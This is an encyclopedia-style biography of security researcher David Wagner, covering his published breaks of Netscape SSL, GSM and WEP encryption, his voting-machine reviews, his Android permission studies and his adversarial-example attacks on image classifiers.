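# David Wagner: from breaking ciphers to securing language models

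## Education and the attacks on Netscape, GSM and Wi-Fi encryption

David Wagner (born 1974) is an American computer scientist who works on computer security and is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley. He became known as a graduate student for breaking encryption that millions of people relied on in the Netscape web browser, GSM mobile phones and the first generation of Wi-Fi. He has since examined voting machines and smartphone permissions, and much of his later work concerns attacks on machine learning systems, including language models.

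Wagner took an A.B. in mathematics at Princeton in 1995, then an M.S. (1999) and a Ph.D. (2000) in computer science at Berkeley, according to the reviewer biography in SoS-VO's *SoS Paper Competition Review Team*. Eric Brewer advised him at Berkeley, according to Dark Reading's author page, *David Wagner*. His thesis was on static analysis, which means searching a program's source code for security bugs without running it. In *A First Step Towards Automated Detection of Buffer Overrun Vulnerabilities*, Wagner, Foster and colleagues (2000) applied static analysis to buffer overruns, where a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. They turned the search into a calculation about ranges of integers, and their prototype found remotely exploitable holes that an earlier manual audit had missed in a large, widely used software package.

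### Netscape's random numbers

In 1995 Netscape's browser was fast becoming the standard way to use the web, and shops hoped to take credit card numbers through it. The browser protected these numbers with SSL, Netscape's encryption protocol, which needs a secret key that no eavesdropper can guess. A computer cannot produce a truly random key by calculation alone, so it starts from a short unpredictable value, the seed, which a pseudorandom number generator expands into a longer stream of random-looking numbers. The same seed always gives the same stream, so anyone who can guess the seed can work out the key, however long it is.

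Netscape would not publish how it chose its seeds. Wagner and his officemate Ian Goldberg worked it out by decompiling the program by hand, and Goldberg announced the result on the cypherpunks mailing list on 17 September 1995 in *Netscape SSL implementation cracked!* (Goldberg, 1995). Goldberg and Wagner later explained in *Randomness and the Netscape Browser* that the Unix version used a fixed formula whose only inputs were the time of day (in seconds and microseconds), the number the operating system had given the browser's process, and the number of the parent process that had launched it.

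In a reply on the same list three days later, Wagner (1995) wrote that the severity of the problem "all depends on the threat model." A threat model is a description of what an attacker knows, can do and wants, used to judge a system's security. He distinguished an attacker with an account on the victim's machine from one who could only watch the network.

The attack is easy for someone with an account. A standard command lists the process numbers, and a tool that records network traffic gives the time to within a second. Only the microseconds remain unknown, and they have a million possible values. The browser drew two numbers in a row from its generator, sent the first unencrypted to the server as a "challenge", and kept the second as the secret key. So the attacker runs the formula on each candidate seed until the computed challenge matches the intercepted one, and the next number generated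 is the key. Trying all million candidates took about 25 seconds on a Hewlett-Packard workstation.

An attacker without an account must also guess the process numbers. Each has 15 bits, but Netscape shifted one by 12 places and added it to the other, so they overlapped and together contributed only 27 bits. The microseconds add about 20 more. The seed therefore has at most 47 bits, or roughly 140 trillion possible values, in a product that advertised 128-bit keys.

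Trying all 140 trillion seeds allowed by the 47-bit ceiling would take that workstation more than a century, but the process numbers were predictable enough to make an attack practical. The parent's number was often 1. Mail sent to a nonexistent user on the victim's machine would bounce back with a recent process number in its header. If such hints narrow the process number to a hundred candidates, a hundred million seeds remain, which the workstation could try in about 40 minutes. Goldberg and Wagner expected that a remote attacker would need only minutes, but the program they released assumed the process numbers were known, and Wagner conceded in his reply that they did not yet know how long a remote attack would take.

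Most users had the free international version, which US export rules limited to 40-bit keys. Volunteers using many machines had already broken such keys by trying every possibility, in as little as 30 hours. The seed flaw greatly reduced the computation needed to attack these users, and it made it feasible to attack American customers with 128-bit keys, which had been impossible before.

Netscape's marketing vice president admitted the flaw on the Monday after the posting and promised a free fix, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Security Flaws Discovered in Netscape's Browser Software* (1995). In its first statement, Netscape (1995) said it would increase the unpredictable input from about 30 bits to about 300 and have outside experts check the work. A week later, Netscape (1995) announced test versions of the update and published the new seeding code on the internet. Goldberg and Wagner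 gave the company credit for publishing the code but noted that its other security-critical code stayed closed. They also reported a claim by Jim Bidzos of RSA Data Security that he had offered to review the product before its first release and that Netscape had declined.

### GSM phones: cloning the card, then breaking the cipher

The complaint about closed designs arose again, with more force, in 1998, this time over GSM, a European digital phone standard then used by about 80 million handsets. Each handset contains a SIM, a smart card holding a secret key that only the operator shares. To check a subscriber, the network sends the card a random number. The card mixes that number with its key and returns the result, which the network compares with its own calculation. The key never leaves the card. Operators could choose their own mixing function, but many used the industry's sample, COMP128,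 whose design was secret.

Marc Briceno, director of the Smartcard Developers Association, a small programmers' group, recovered the secret algorithm, COMP128, and brought in Goldberg and Wagner. They found a flaw within a day, according to American Banker's *Smart Cards*. COMP128 is a hash function, and a good hash function should almost never give the same output for two different inputs, but COMP128 often did. Early in the computation, small groups of bytes mix only with each other, so an attacker can vary two bytes of the challenge and keep the rest fixed until two challenges produce the same answer. Which challenges collide depends on only two bytes of the secret key, so the attacker can look up those bytes in a table computed in advance.

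Goldberg (1998) gave figures for this attack in a mailing-list reply. It needed about 175,000 queries to the card, which took a little under eight hours at 6.25 queries a second, and then about 2¹⁵ trial runs of COMP128, which took five seconds on a PC. These figures make sense if the 16-byte key is treated as eight pairs of bytes. Each pair takes about 25,000 queries, so seven pairs take 175,000. For the last pair it is quicker to try the 65,536 possible values, half of which are needed on average. This worked for the more than 90% of keys that were "weak" in COMP128. Goldberg guessed that the strongest keys would need 1.4 million queries, or about two and a half days with the card in the reader.

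An attacker therefore had to hold the victim's SIM for most of a working day, and the industry based its reply on this. *Researchers Crack Code In Cell Phones* (Markoff, 1998) reported that the president of the phone company Omnipoint praised the researchers but saw no risk of fraud. He also stressed that nobody could extract the codes from the airwaves, according to RFE/RL's *Europe* (1998). The North American GSM Alliance told American Banker that laboratory copies of SIMs were nothing new and that nobody had cloned a GSM handset since the technology came to market in 1992. The two sides disagreed less about over-the-air attacks than the headlines suggested. Wagner (1998) wrote that it was "a bit premature" to call such attacks feasible, since the group had not done the experiment. He objected to the secrecy of the design, and told American Banker that the break would not have come so quickly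 if the design had been open to public scrutiny.

GSM encrypts conversations with a separate algorithm, A5, and the work also showed that the last ten bits of its 64-bit key were always zero. This makes an exhaustive search 1,024 times shorter. Briceno told Markoff that he could think of no reason except deliberate weakening for surveillance, and an engineer at Qualcomm, which had a competing standard, agreed. Stewart Baker, a former lawyer for the US National Security Agency, answered that there might be other reasons, and the motive remained uncertain.

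A5 is a stream cipher, which encrypts a message by XORing it with a pseudorandom keystream. XOR gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree, so applying the same keystream again restores the message. A keystream must never be reused for another message. GSM used a stronger version, A5/1, for about 130 million customers in Europe and a weaker one, A5/2, for another 100 million elsewhere. At a conference in 1999, Goldberg and Wagner announced an attack on A5/2 that took only about 2¹⁶ steps and left the cipher with no security.

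A5/1 was harder to break. Biryukov, Shamir and Wagner (2000), in *Real Time Cryptanalysis of A5/1 on a PC*, exploited the fact that the cipher's whole internal state is 64 bits, spread over three registers of 19, 22 and 23 bits. Anyone who learns the state at one moment can run the cipher backwards to the start of the current frame (a 4.6-millisecond slice of the call) and work out the conversation's key. Jovan Golić had earlier proposed storing many states on disk, each with the output it produces, and waiting for one of them to appear in a call. A match becomes likely when the number of stored states times the number of observed ones reaches about 2⁶⁴. Affordable disks held about 2³⁵ states and a two-minute call supplied about 2²², so the product fell short by a factor of roughly a hundred.

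Biryukov and colleagues closed the gap by storing only states whose output begins with a particular 16-bit pattern. A program then needs to consult the slow disk only when that pattern appears, about 64 times in two minutes of a call instead of four million. Finding each of these states would normally require generating and discarding 65,000 others. But in A5/1, the bits that control the registers' movement stay separate from the bits that form the output for about 16 steps, so they could construct the special states directly. They also favored states that real calls reach more often than chance would suggest. In a second attack, they stored a sample of the special states and used a computable function to link the others to it, which reduced the data needed to two seconds of the call.

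| Attack on A5/1 | Preparation, done once | Keystream needed | Disk storage | Time to find a key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased birthday, first setting | 2⁴² steps | 2 minutes | 4 × 73 GB | 1 second |
| Biased birthday, second setting | 2⁴⁸ steps | 2 minutes | 2 × 73 GB | 1 second |
| Random subgraph | 2⁴⁸ steps | 2 seconds | 4 × 73 GB | minutes |

The researchers implemented the attacks but ran only samples of the preparation stage. They assumed that the attacker knows the keystream for the stated time, which requires both recording the phone's encrypted transmission and knowing its unencrypted content. They also stated that they were making no claim about the security of real networks.

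When Biryukov and Shamir's first draft became known in December 1999, before Wagner was an author, one mobile provider called the claim "garbage" and an industry consortium called it an "academic exercise", according to *Pair Claim Cracking Cellular Code* (Seyfer, 1999). About a decade later, the operators' association, the GSMA, still held that no published work had led to a practical attack on live networks, because capturing a call from the radio signal was so difficult. It added that a stronger algorithm, A5/3, was being introduced. The argument about the difficulty of capturing calls failed in December 2010, when the researchers Karsten Nohl and Sylvain Munaut publicly intercepted and decrypted GSM traffic using cheap modified phones and a large precomputed table.

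### WEP and the repeated keystream

Wi-Fi signals were not hard to intercept, since any laptop's wireless card could receive them. The 802.11 standard for wireless networks included an encryption scheme named Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP). In 2001, Borisov, Goldberg and Wagner showed in *Intercepting Mobile Communications* that WEP failed at all three of its aims: keeping traffic private, keeping outsiders off the network and detecting tampering.

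WEP used RC4, a well-regarded stream cipher, with a secret key that everyone on a network usually shared and rarely changed. To avoid repeating the keystream, the sender gave each packet a number, called the initialization vector (IV), and fed both the key and the IV into RC4. The sender transmitted the IV unencrypted because the receiver needed it. Two packets encrypted with the same key and IV had the same keystream.

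A single letter is enough to show why that matters. Take the keystream byte 10110010. The letter A (01000001) encrypts to 11110011, and D (01000100) encrypts to 11110110. XOR the two ciphertexts and the keystream cancels, leaving 00000101, which is exactly A ⊕ D. An eavesdropper who knows that the first letter was A can now compute the second without ever touching the key. In general

C₁ ⊕ C₂ = (P₁ ⊕ K) ⊕ (P₂ ⊕ K) = P₁ ⊕ P₂,

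where P is a plaintext, C its ciphertext and K the shared keystream. Network traffic is full of predictable text such as login prompts, and an attacker can always supply some by sending the victim an email. Even with no known text, ordinary language has enough redundancy that one can often untangle both messages from their XOR.

The standard fixed the IV at 24 bits, which allows 16,777,216 values. A busy access point sending 1,500-byte packets at 5 megabits per second uses them all in less than half a day. Choosing IVs at random makes repeats occur much sooner, just as a group of only 23 people has an even chance of a shared birthday. With N possible values, the chance of no repeat among n packets is about e^(−n²/2N). Setting this to one half gives n = √(2N ln 2), or about 4,800 packets. Borisov and colleagues gave a round figure of 5,000 packets and described this as a few minutes of transmission,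 but the busy access point would send that many in about 12 seconds.

Real equipment often repeated IVs sooner than random selection would have. The cards they examined reset the IV to zero each time the user inserted them and then counted upwards, so low values recurred constantly. The standard did not require the IV to change between packets. With enough time, an attacker could collect the keystream for every IV in a table of about 24 gigabytes and then decrypt all later traffic immediately. Longer keys did not help, because the size of the table depends only on the IV, so the "128-bit" products that manufacturers sold as an upgrade were equally vulnerable.

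WEP also failed to prevent tampering. It added a checksum to each message before encrypting it, so that the receiver could detect changes. But the checksum, CRC-32, is meant to catch accidental errors, and it is linear: c(x ⊕ y) = c(x) ⊕ c(y). An attacker can flip chosen bits of an encrypted message M without knowing the key or what M says. The attacker writes those bits as a pattern Δ, computes c(Δ), and XORs Δ into the encrypted message and c(Δ) into the encrypted checksum. After decryption, the receiver sees the message M ⊕ Δ with the checksum c(M) ⊕ c(Δ), which by linearity is the correct checksum for the altered message.

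More seriously, this lets an attacker read packets as well as corrupt them, because the access point holds the key and decrypts whatever it receives. He can change the destination address of a captured packet to that of a machine he controls, make a compensating change so that the address header still passes its own check, and retransmit the packet. The access point then decrypts it and sends it to him over the internet. Without an internet connection, he can flip two bits 16 places apart and see whether the recipient acknowledges the packet. The recipient does so only if the two original bits differed, so each attempt reveals one bit of information about the message.

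Borisov and colleagues had carried out passive eavesdropping with off-the-shelf cards and altered driver settings. They had not built the active attacks, which needed modified firmware, though the algebra leaves little doubt that they would work. They acknowledged that Jesse Walker, and separately Dan Simon and colleagues, had warned of the repeated IVs in 2000. As far as they knew, the checksum flaws had not been reported before. WEP was a published standard, so secrecy was not quite the problem this time, but cryptographers had not examined it before its adoption, and even reading it cost hundreds of dollars.

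In the meantime, they advised users to treat the wireless network as untrusted, like the internet, and to run a separate encrypted connection over it. Later in 2001 Scott Fluhrer, Itsik Mantin and Adi Shamir published a way to recover the WEP key itself. The industry introduced WPA as a stopgap in 2003. WPA kept RC4 so that it could run on existing hardware, but it lengthened the packet counter to 48 bits, derived a new key for each packet and added an integrity check that depends on a secret key. WPA2 followed in 2004 and replaced RC4 with the block cipher AES.

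### Ciphers and a sandbox

In these years Wagner also built systems and invented general methods of attack. With Bruce Schneier and four others he designed Twofish (1998), a block cipher, which encrypts data in fixed-size chunks. It was a finalist in the US government competition that chose AES. The slide attack (1999, with Biryukov) applies to ciphers that repeat an identical round many times. The attacker looks for two messages, one of which is the result of applying a single round to the other. Once he has such a pair, adding more rounds gives no protection. In the boomerang attack, which Wagner published alone the same year, the attacker encrypts two related messages, changes both ciphertexts in the same way, decrypts them and checks whether the original relation comes back. This lets him combine two patterns that each cover half of a cipher when no single pattern covers the whole. Janus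 (1996), with Goldberg, Randi Thomas and Brewer, was a sandbox for the helper programs that opened files from the web. At the time, a malicious file could take over such a program and do anything its user could. Janus intercepted the program's requests to the operating system, such as to open a file or a network connection, and refused any that a short written policy did not allow. This limited the damage the program could do without fixing its bugs.

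## Voting machines, Android permissions and the Berkeley career

Wagner joined the Berkeley faculty after finishing his Ph.D. in 2000. He became a full professor in 2010 and chaired computer science from 2020 to 2022. He holds the Carl J. Penther Chair in Engineering, according to a copy of his home page that Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026.

Wagner's student work was mostly on ciphers, where a researcher can prove a break by computing the key. Election security is harder to judge because it also depends on poll workers, locks and paper records.

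### SERVE: voting over the internet

In December 2001 Congress told the US Department of Defense to test electronic voting for military personnel and citizens overseas. The result was SERVE, a $22 million system built by Accenture and its subcontractors. Voters from 50 counties in seven states would register and vote in the 2004 elections from any Windows PC with a web browser. Its planners expected up to 100,000 votes that year and wanted to find out whether a similar system could serve all six million eligible people.

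The department asked a group of outside experts to review the project's security. After two meetings, four of them (David Jefferson, Aviel Rubin, Barbara Simons and Wagner) published their own critique in January 2004 and called for an end to the project. *Analyzing Internet voting security* (Jefferson, Rubin and colleagues, 2004) is a shorter version.

SERVE protected the connection between voter and server with Netscape's SSL, but SSL does not help a voter who has connected to the wrong server. The voter's browser checked only that the server had a valid certificate, and an attacker could have one too. The attacker could sit between the voter and the real server, with a separate encrypted session to each, and read everything that passed. He could forward the votes he liked and, for the others, imitate the whole voting session, so that the voter believed the ballot had been cast although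 the real server never received it.

The voter's own computer was another weak point, since a virus there could change the vote before SSL encrypted it. In 2001 the Code Red worm infected 360,000 computers in 14 hours, more than three times the number of votes SERVE expected. Ballot secrecy was also doubtful, because the central server briefly decrypted each ballot to separate it from the voter's name, and an administrator could look at it then. A county official could also link votes to names by downloading ballots so often that each batch contained only one new vote and one new name.

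The critics based their argument on SERVE's design and on attacks on other systems. They did not break into SERVE, and they said that nobody could estimate the probability of a successful attack. But most of the weaknesses were in the PC and the internet, so Accenture could not remove them by improving its code. A trial would not have settled the question, because an election with an undetected attack would look like a successful one. The critics supported better voting arrangements for troops abroad and suggested dedicated voting kiosks as a starting point.

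On January 30, 2004, Deputy Secretary of Defense Paul Wolfowitz decided not to use SERVE that year. Jefferson and colleagues wrote that the Pentagon had cited security concerns. *Secure Electronic Registration and Voting Experiment*, an internal Department of Defense report, instead gave the reason that the public criticism could undermine confidence in the system. The department then stopped the independent testing, so nobody checked the critique against a finished, accredited product. The critics did not speak for the whole review group, which had eight members by their count and ten by the department's.

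### California's Top-to-Bottom Review

By February 2006 Wagner was on a technical advisory board for California's Secretary of State. In a report for that board, *Security Analysis of the Diebold AccuBasic Interpreter*, Wagner, Jefferson and Bishop (2006) examined part of the software in Diebold's voting machines. One reason they gave was that the independent laboratories that tested voting systems had not thoroughly reviewed the scripts this software ran.

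In 2007 a new Secretary of State, Debra Bowen, ordered a much wider examination, the Top-to-Bottom Review. Vendors kept out four of the eight original systems because they did not plan to use them in California after that year, and Election Systems and Software delivered a fifth, InkaVote Plus, too late. The remaining three came from Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia. Matt Bishop of UC Davis led the accessibility study and the "red teams", which tried to break into the machines. Wagner was principal investigator for the source code and documentation reviews, and he also helped review the Diebold code. The documentation reviewers had the testing laboratories' reports, state test data and papers on how counties should use the machines, according to the California Secretary of State.

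*Source Code Review of the Sequoia Voting System* (Blaze, Cordero and colleagues, 2007) describes the conditions the team worked under. The code reached Berkeley on June 7, and the report was due by July 20. Eight people worked in an alarmed room on computers cut off from the internet, and they locked the drives in a safe when nobody was there. Sequoia's code ran to more than 800,000 lines. They estimated that a trained engineer could review 100 lines an hour, so one reading would take 8,000 hours, or about half a year for all eight working full time. They therefore chose the parts that mattered most for security, and moved on once they had found several holes of one kind. They ran a static analysis tool, the kind of program Wagner's thesis was about, but it raised many false alarms and they did most of the work by hand. The voting machines were in Sacramento, mainly for the red teams. Nobody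 confirmed that the source code matched the software that counties ran.

Even this partial reading turned up flaws throughout the system, which Blaze and colleagues sorted into four classes:

- **Data integrity.** A poll worker carrying a results cartridge back to the county office could change the votes on it.
- **Cryptography.** Sequoia had written its secret keys permanently into the software, apparently the same ones for every customer. Anyone with brief access to a similar machine in another state could extract the keys that protected elections in California.
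- **Access control.** An insider could get around the protections and audit logs on the central vote-counting computers.
- **Software engineering.** The code contained many programming errors, including buffer overruns.

The other two systems had similar problems. In a conference talk that summer, *Report on the California top-to-bottom review*, Wagner gave examples from all three. One of Diebold's passwords was "diebold". Sequoia had invented its own password encryption, which only added three letters to the end, so that "sekret" became something like "sekretXYZ". In one place Diebold's code reserved space for a single character and then copied a whole file name into it, which is the simplest kind of buffer overrun.

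Some of the mistakes resembled ones Wagner had exploited as a student. Diebold's touchscreen machine stored votes in the order voters cast them and gave each record an ID from a pseudorandom number generator. Election officials knew the seed, so they could regenerate the IDs and recover the order. Hart's machine shuffled its records, but it also wrote a checksum of each one to an audit log in the original order, using a CRC, the type of checksum that had failed in WEP. Anyone with both files could compute the checksums of the shuffled records and match them to the log to recover the order. Someone who had also noted when each person voted could then work out how that person had voted.

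The most serious finding was that malicious code could spread through a whole county. With Diebold's system, an attacker would first write malicious data to one memory card. When workers loaded the card at county headquarters on election night, the data would exploit a flaw in the software that read it and take over the central computers. These would then infect the cards the county prepared for every polling place in the next election. Hart's system allowed a faster route, because workers connected each voting machine directly to a county PC after the election. An infected machine could take over the PC, which could then replace the software on every machine connected later, since the machines accepted its instructions without checking their source. On some of the systems, a voter could introduce the code in under a minute while voting, according to Bishop and Wagner (2007), in *Risks of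 E-voting*.

In *California source code study results*, Rubin (2007) wrote that the reports should end the use of these machines in public elections. On August 3, 2007, Bowen instead withdrew approval from all three systems and immediately restored it with conditions, according to Government Technology's *California Decertifies Voting Machines, Conditions Applied for Use*. Counties could use Diebold and Sequoia touchscreens only for early voting and, on election day, one per polling place for voters with disabilities. They had to count every vote from those machines by hand. Hart's touchscreens had looser auditing rules and no limit on how many could be used, and the digital-rights group EFF noted that the state considered them less vulnerable in some ways. Paper-ballot scanners stayed in use, under tighter security and auditing. Counties also had to reinstall the software on all equipment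 and keep it off modems and wireless networks.

These orders were less disruptive than they might have been, since at least two-thirds of California's voters had used paper ballots the previous November. Bowen also withdrew approval from InkaVote Plus because it was delivered late, and restored it with conditions in January 2008. Diebold's systems, by then under the name Premier, kept some form of approval until August 2019.

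### The dispute over polling-place procedures

Sequoia had already objected at a public hearing on July 30. Sequoia Voting Systems (2007) argued that the red teams had in effect removed a bank's front door, guard, tellers and alarm before picking the lock on the vault. The company claimed that none of the attacks could succeed in a real election, which had tamper-evident seals, cameras, tests before voting began, and a paper record that each voter could check. After Bowen's decision, the association representing California's counties also called the results unrealistic, according to Government Technology. The association pointed out that the machines had passed federal and state tests, and complained that Bowen had not consulted the officials who ran elections.

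The reviewers did not dispute that they had left procedures out. Bishop (2007) wrote in *Overview of Red Team Reports* that the red teams had made no assumptions about them. Matt Blaze, who led the Sequoia code review, and his colleagues explained that county practices were outside the scope the state had set, and accepted that the practical danger of a flaw depended on those practices. But they warned that Sequoia's seals and procedures seemed to rely on the software being much more secure than it was. In *California voting systems code review now released*, Blaze (2007) answered the charge of unrealistic testing more bluntly, writing that the red teams had succeeded because the built-in protections "simply don't work properly."

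Sequoia's best argument was the paper record. Blaze and colleagues agreed that audits could catch some attacks, but they found that altered software could make the machine print the wrong votes on paper. Voters would then have to notice the error, and Sequoia offered no evidence that enough of them checked. The company proposed a fairer test, an attack on a simulated county with all its normal safeguards, but the review did not include one. It therefore showed that the machines were not secure on their own, but not how often a well-run county would catch an attacker. Bowen's hand counts made sense under either view, because they relied on the paper record that Sequoia had recommended and did not require anyone to trust the software.

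Bishop and Wagner noted that election officials had bought the machines in good faith because the machines had passed federal testing, but that this testing had repeatedly missed the flaws. The two researchers wanted paper records that voters could check and officials would audit after each election, which only 16 states then required.

Wagner could by then press for this nationally. In November 2007 he was serving on the Technical Guidelines Development Committee, which helps the federal Election Assistance Commission write its voluntary standards for voting systems. He had also cofounded ACCURATE, a research center on voting. Earlier he had advised an American Civil Liberties Union committee on touchscreen voting, according to CITRIS, a University of California research institute.

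### Android permissions

On early Android phones, security depended heavily on the user's judgment. An app had to request permission for actions such as reading contacts or using the camera. The phone displayed the full list of requests before installation, and the user could either accept all of them or not install the app.

Adrienne Porter Felt, one of Wagner's Ph.D. students, studied whether this worked. In *Android Permissions Demystified*, Felt, Chin and colleagues (2011) examined whether developers requested only the permissions their apps needed. An unnecessary permission is harmless while the app works as intended, but an attacker who exploits a bug in the app can use that permission.

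To answer the question, they needed to know which permission each Android function required, but Google's documentation gave this for only 78 functions. They modified Android 2.2 to record every permission check, then ran automated tests that called its functions with many different inputs. This produced a map of 1,259 calls that required a permission. Their tool, Stowaway, listed the calls a compiled app made, used the map to look up the permissions they required, and compared these with the permissions the app had requested. If an app requested internet, contacts and camera access but its calls needed only the internet, Stowaway would flag the other two. The developer might have requested camera access to take photographs, without realizing that an app needs no permission to have the phone's own camera app take them.

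The researchers collected 940 apps and checked 40 of them by hand to measure Stowaway's errors. In those 40, about 7% of the permissions it flagged as unnecessary were in fact needed. Of the other 900 apps, Stowaway flagged 323, or 36%, as requesting more permissions than they needed. Most of these had only one extra permission, which suggests confusion among developers more than deliberate overreach. The researchers traced many cases to poor documentation, similar-sounding permission names and copied code.

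A year later, in *Android Permissions: User Attention, Comprehension, and Behavior*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) studied how users respond to the permission list. They surveyed 308 Android users online and interviewed another 25 in a laboratory. To measure attention, the survey asked what people had looked at the last time they installed an app, and the researchers watched the laboratory participants install one. In both studies, 17% paid attention to permissions. In the laboratory, 42% did not know that the permission list existed.

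To measure comprehension, the survey asked each person what three permissions allowed an app to do. Respondents answered 21% of these questions correctly, and only 3% got all three right. If everyone had had a 21% chance on each question, fewer than 1% would have got all three right, so a small group probably did understand the warnings. Some users also acted on them, since a fifth of the laboratory participants could describe a time when they had cancelled an installation because of permissions. The laboratory sample was small, and people who answer an online survey may differ from other users, but the low attention rate is more believable because the two methods agreed.

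Google changed the design with Android 6.0 in 2015. Apps now had to ask for sensitive permissions, such as location or contacts, while running, and the user could refuse one and still use the app. Android granted low-risk permissions automatically. Later versions let the user allow access only while using the app (2019) or just once (2020).

### Students, collaborators and honors

Felt finished her Ph.D. in 2012 with a dissertation on permission systems and went to Google, where she worked on the Chrome browser's security warnings and on moving websites to encrypted connections. Before she left Berkeley, she and Wagner examined 100 Chrome extensions with Nicholas Carlini, then an undergraduate there, and found 70 vulnerabilities in 40 of them. Carlini stayed for a Ph.D. with Wagner, working first on software security and then on attacks against neural networks. He graduated in 2018, joined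 Google's AI research group and moved to Anthropic in 2025.

Chawin Sitawarin, another of Wagner's Ph.D. students, worked on making image classifiers harder to fool and later joined Google DeepMind. The DBLP bibliography lists a 2023 paper by Sitawarin and Wagner on classifiers that recognize an object by its parts, and another by Wagner and Yizheng Chen on a collection of vulnerable source code for training programs that look for bugs. Sizhe Chen, who works on defending language models against prompt injection, was a member of Wagner's group in March 2026.

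Wagner's Berkeley collaborators Chris Karlof and Naveen Sastry helped with the 2006 Diebold study and then joined the Sequoia code review. They and Wagner had earlier designed TinySec, an encryption system for small battery-powered wireless sensors.

Wagner has held a Sloan Research Fellowship and a Digital Government Fellowship from the Computing Research Association, according to CITRIS, and he has won awards for his teaching. One of his papers with Carlini won best student paper at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2017, and another, also written with Anish Athalye, won a best paper award at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2018.

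## Attacks on image classifiers and their defenses

Wagner and Carlini's two award-winning papers concern adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine learning model gets them wrong. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that such changes can fool neural networks that classify images. In one of their pictures, noise too faint for a person to notice makes a network label a school bus as an ostrich.

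Wagner and Carlini, then his Ph.D. student, attacked speech recognition before they attacked image classifiers. In *Hidden Voice Commands* (2016), they and six colleagues produced audio that speech recognition software recognized as commands but that did not sound like speech to people. Such audio, played in a video, might make a phone open a malicious web page. The recordings were not quite adversarial examples, because they did not resemble ordinary input. In *Reflecting on “Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks”*, Carlini (2022) recalled that only a year before their best-known paper, he and Wagner had been security researchers uninformed about machine learning.

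### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, treated the search for an adversarial example as a minimization problem. A classifier gives every possible label a score and chooses the label with the highest score. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The attacker, who has full access to the network, picks a wrong label as the target and looks for the smallest change δ to an image x that makes the network choose that label.

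A label flips abruptly, which gives a search nothing to follow until it has already succeeded. Carlini and Wagner therefore replaced the condition "the network chooses the target" with a quantity that shrinks gradually as the attack gets closer. The attack minimizes

‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max(largest non-target score − target score, −κ).

The first term is the size of the change. They built three versions of the attack, which measure this size by the number of altered pixels, by straight-line distance (squared in the formula), or by the largest change to any one pixel.

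The second term, f, measures how far the target class's score is below the highest score among the other classes. Suppose κ is 0, the target's score is 2 and the highest other score is 5. Then f = 3. If the attack raises the target's score to 6 while the other stays at 5, the difference is −1, but f cannot go below −κ, so f = 0. The network now chooses the target class, and the attack can improve further only by making the change to the image smaller. With a larger κ, the attack continues until the target leads by that margin. These high-confidence examples need a bigger change, but they are more likely to fool a second network that the attacker has never seen, a property called transferability.

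The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. If c is too small, their total is lowest when the image is left unchanged. If c is too large, the search moves quickly toward the target label but changes the image more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner found a good value with 20 rounds of binary search. In each round they ran 10,000 steps of gradient descent. Each step calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the total, then adjusts all the pixels to reduce it.

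They compared seven candidates for f, and the results depended heavily on whether f used scores or probabilities. The target's probability is almost flat near the original image and becomes steep only close to success, so a c large enough to start the search was about a million times too large later on. The scores change at a roughly constant rate, so one value of c can work throughout.

The attack never failed on undefended networks. By the first two measures of size, its changes were two to ten times smaller than those of the best earlier attacks. On Inception v3, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel was enough to produce any chosen label.

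### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation was the obvious defense to test, since it was one of the few that then seemed strong. It had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The defender trains one network, then trains a second of the same shape to reproduce the first one's probabilities. Softmax divides all scores by a "temperature" such as 100 during training, but not when the second network is in use.

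The second network learns to compensate for the division by making its scores about 100 times larger. A lead of 5 points becomes a lead of 500, and the losing label's probability falls to roughly e⁻⁵⁰⁰, or 10⁻²¹⁷. In 32-bit arithmetic, both this probability and its gradient round to zero. Attacks that followed the gradient of the probabilities therefore stopped at the first step, although adversarial examples still existed.

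In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, published in July 2016, Carlini and Wagner (2016) shrank the scores again, made two other minor changes to a standard attack, and fooled distilled networks on 96.4% of images of handwritten digits. That same month, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that distillation stopped two earlier attacks. The two results are compatible, since distillation did stop those attacks in their original form. Carlini and Wagner's later attack, which works on scores and so avoids the rounding, succeeded on every image. Raising the temperature from 1 to 100 did not affect how much the attack had to change an image.

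Distillation did force the attacker to make larger changes to images. The average change, measured by distance, rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on digits and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs. Carlini and Wagner called this benefit marginal, which seems fair for a defense that was said to stop nearly every attack. They also fooled the distilled network without access to its gradient, using high-confidence examples (κ = 40) made on an ordinary network.

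Carlini wrote that the European security conference Euro S&P rejected the paper and that its reviewers found "no real insights". By 2022 it was the sixth most cited paper ever to appear at a computer security conference.

### Ten detectors

Since researchers could not make networks classify adversarial examples correctly, others tried to detect and reject the examples instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten such methods from seven papers under three threat models. In the first, the attacker does not know that a detector exists. In the second, the attacker knows everything about it. In the third, the attacker knows how the defender trained the detector but cannot access it, and must develop the attack on a detector trained the same way.

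Six of the ten were much less effective than their designers believed, even against the first attacker, because the designers had tested them with weak attacks. One detector, a small network that inspected the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of adversarial examples from older attacks. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, the best version they could train caught 81% and raised false alarms on 28% of normal images.

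For the second attacker, they designed an adaptive attack, one built against the particular defense under test. When the detector was a separate network, they combined it with the classifier into a single network with one extra label, "adversarial", and ran the usual attack on the combined network. Any image that received an ordinary wrong label had fooled both the classifier and the detector. Adaptive attacks got past all ten detectors. Five had added no robustness, three had added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

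Some detectors relied on a quirk of the test data. One looked for unusual values in an image's least important statistical components, and it worked on handwritten digits. Carlini and Wagner traced the signal to the pixels at the image's border, which are almost always exactly zero in real digits but usually nonzero in adversarial examples. Color photographs have no such border, so the difference disappeared.

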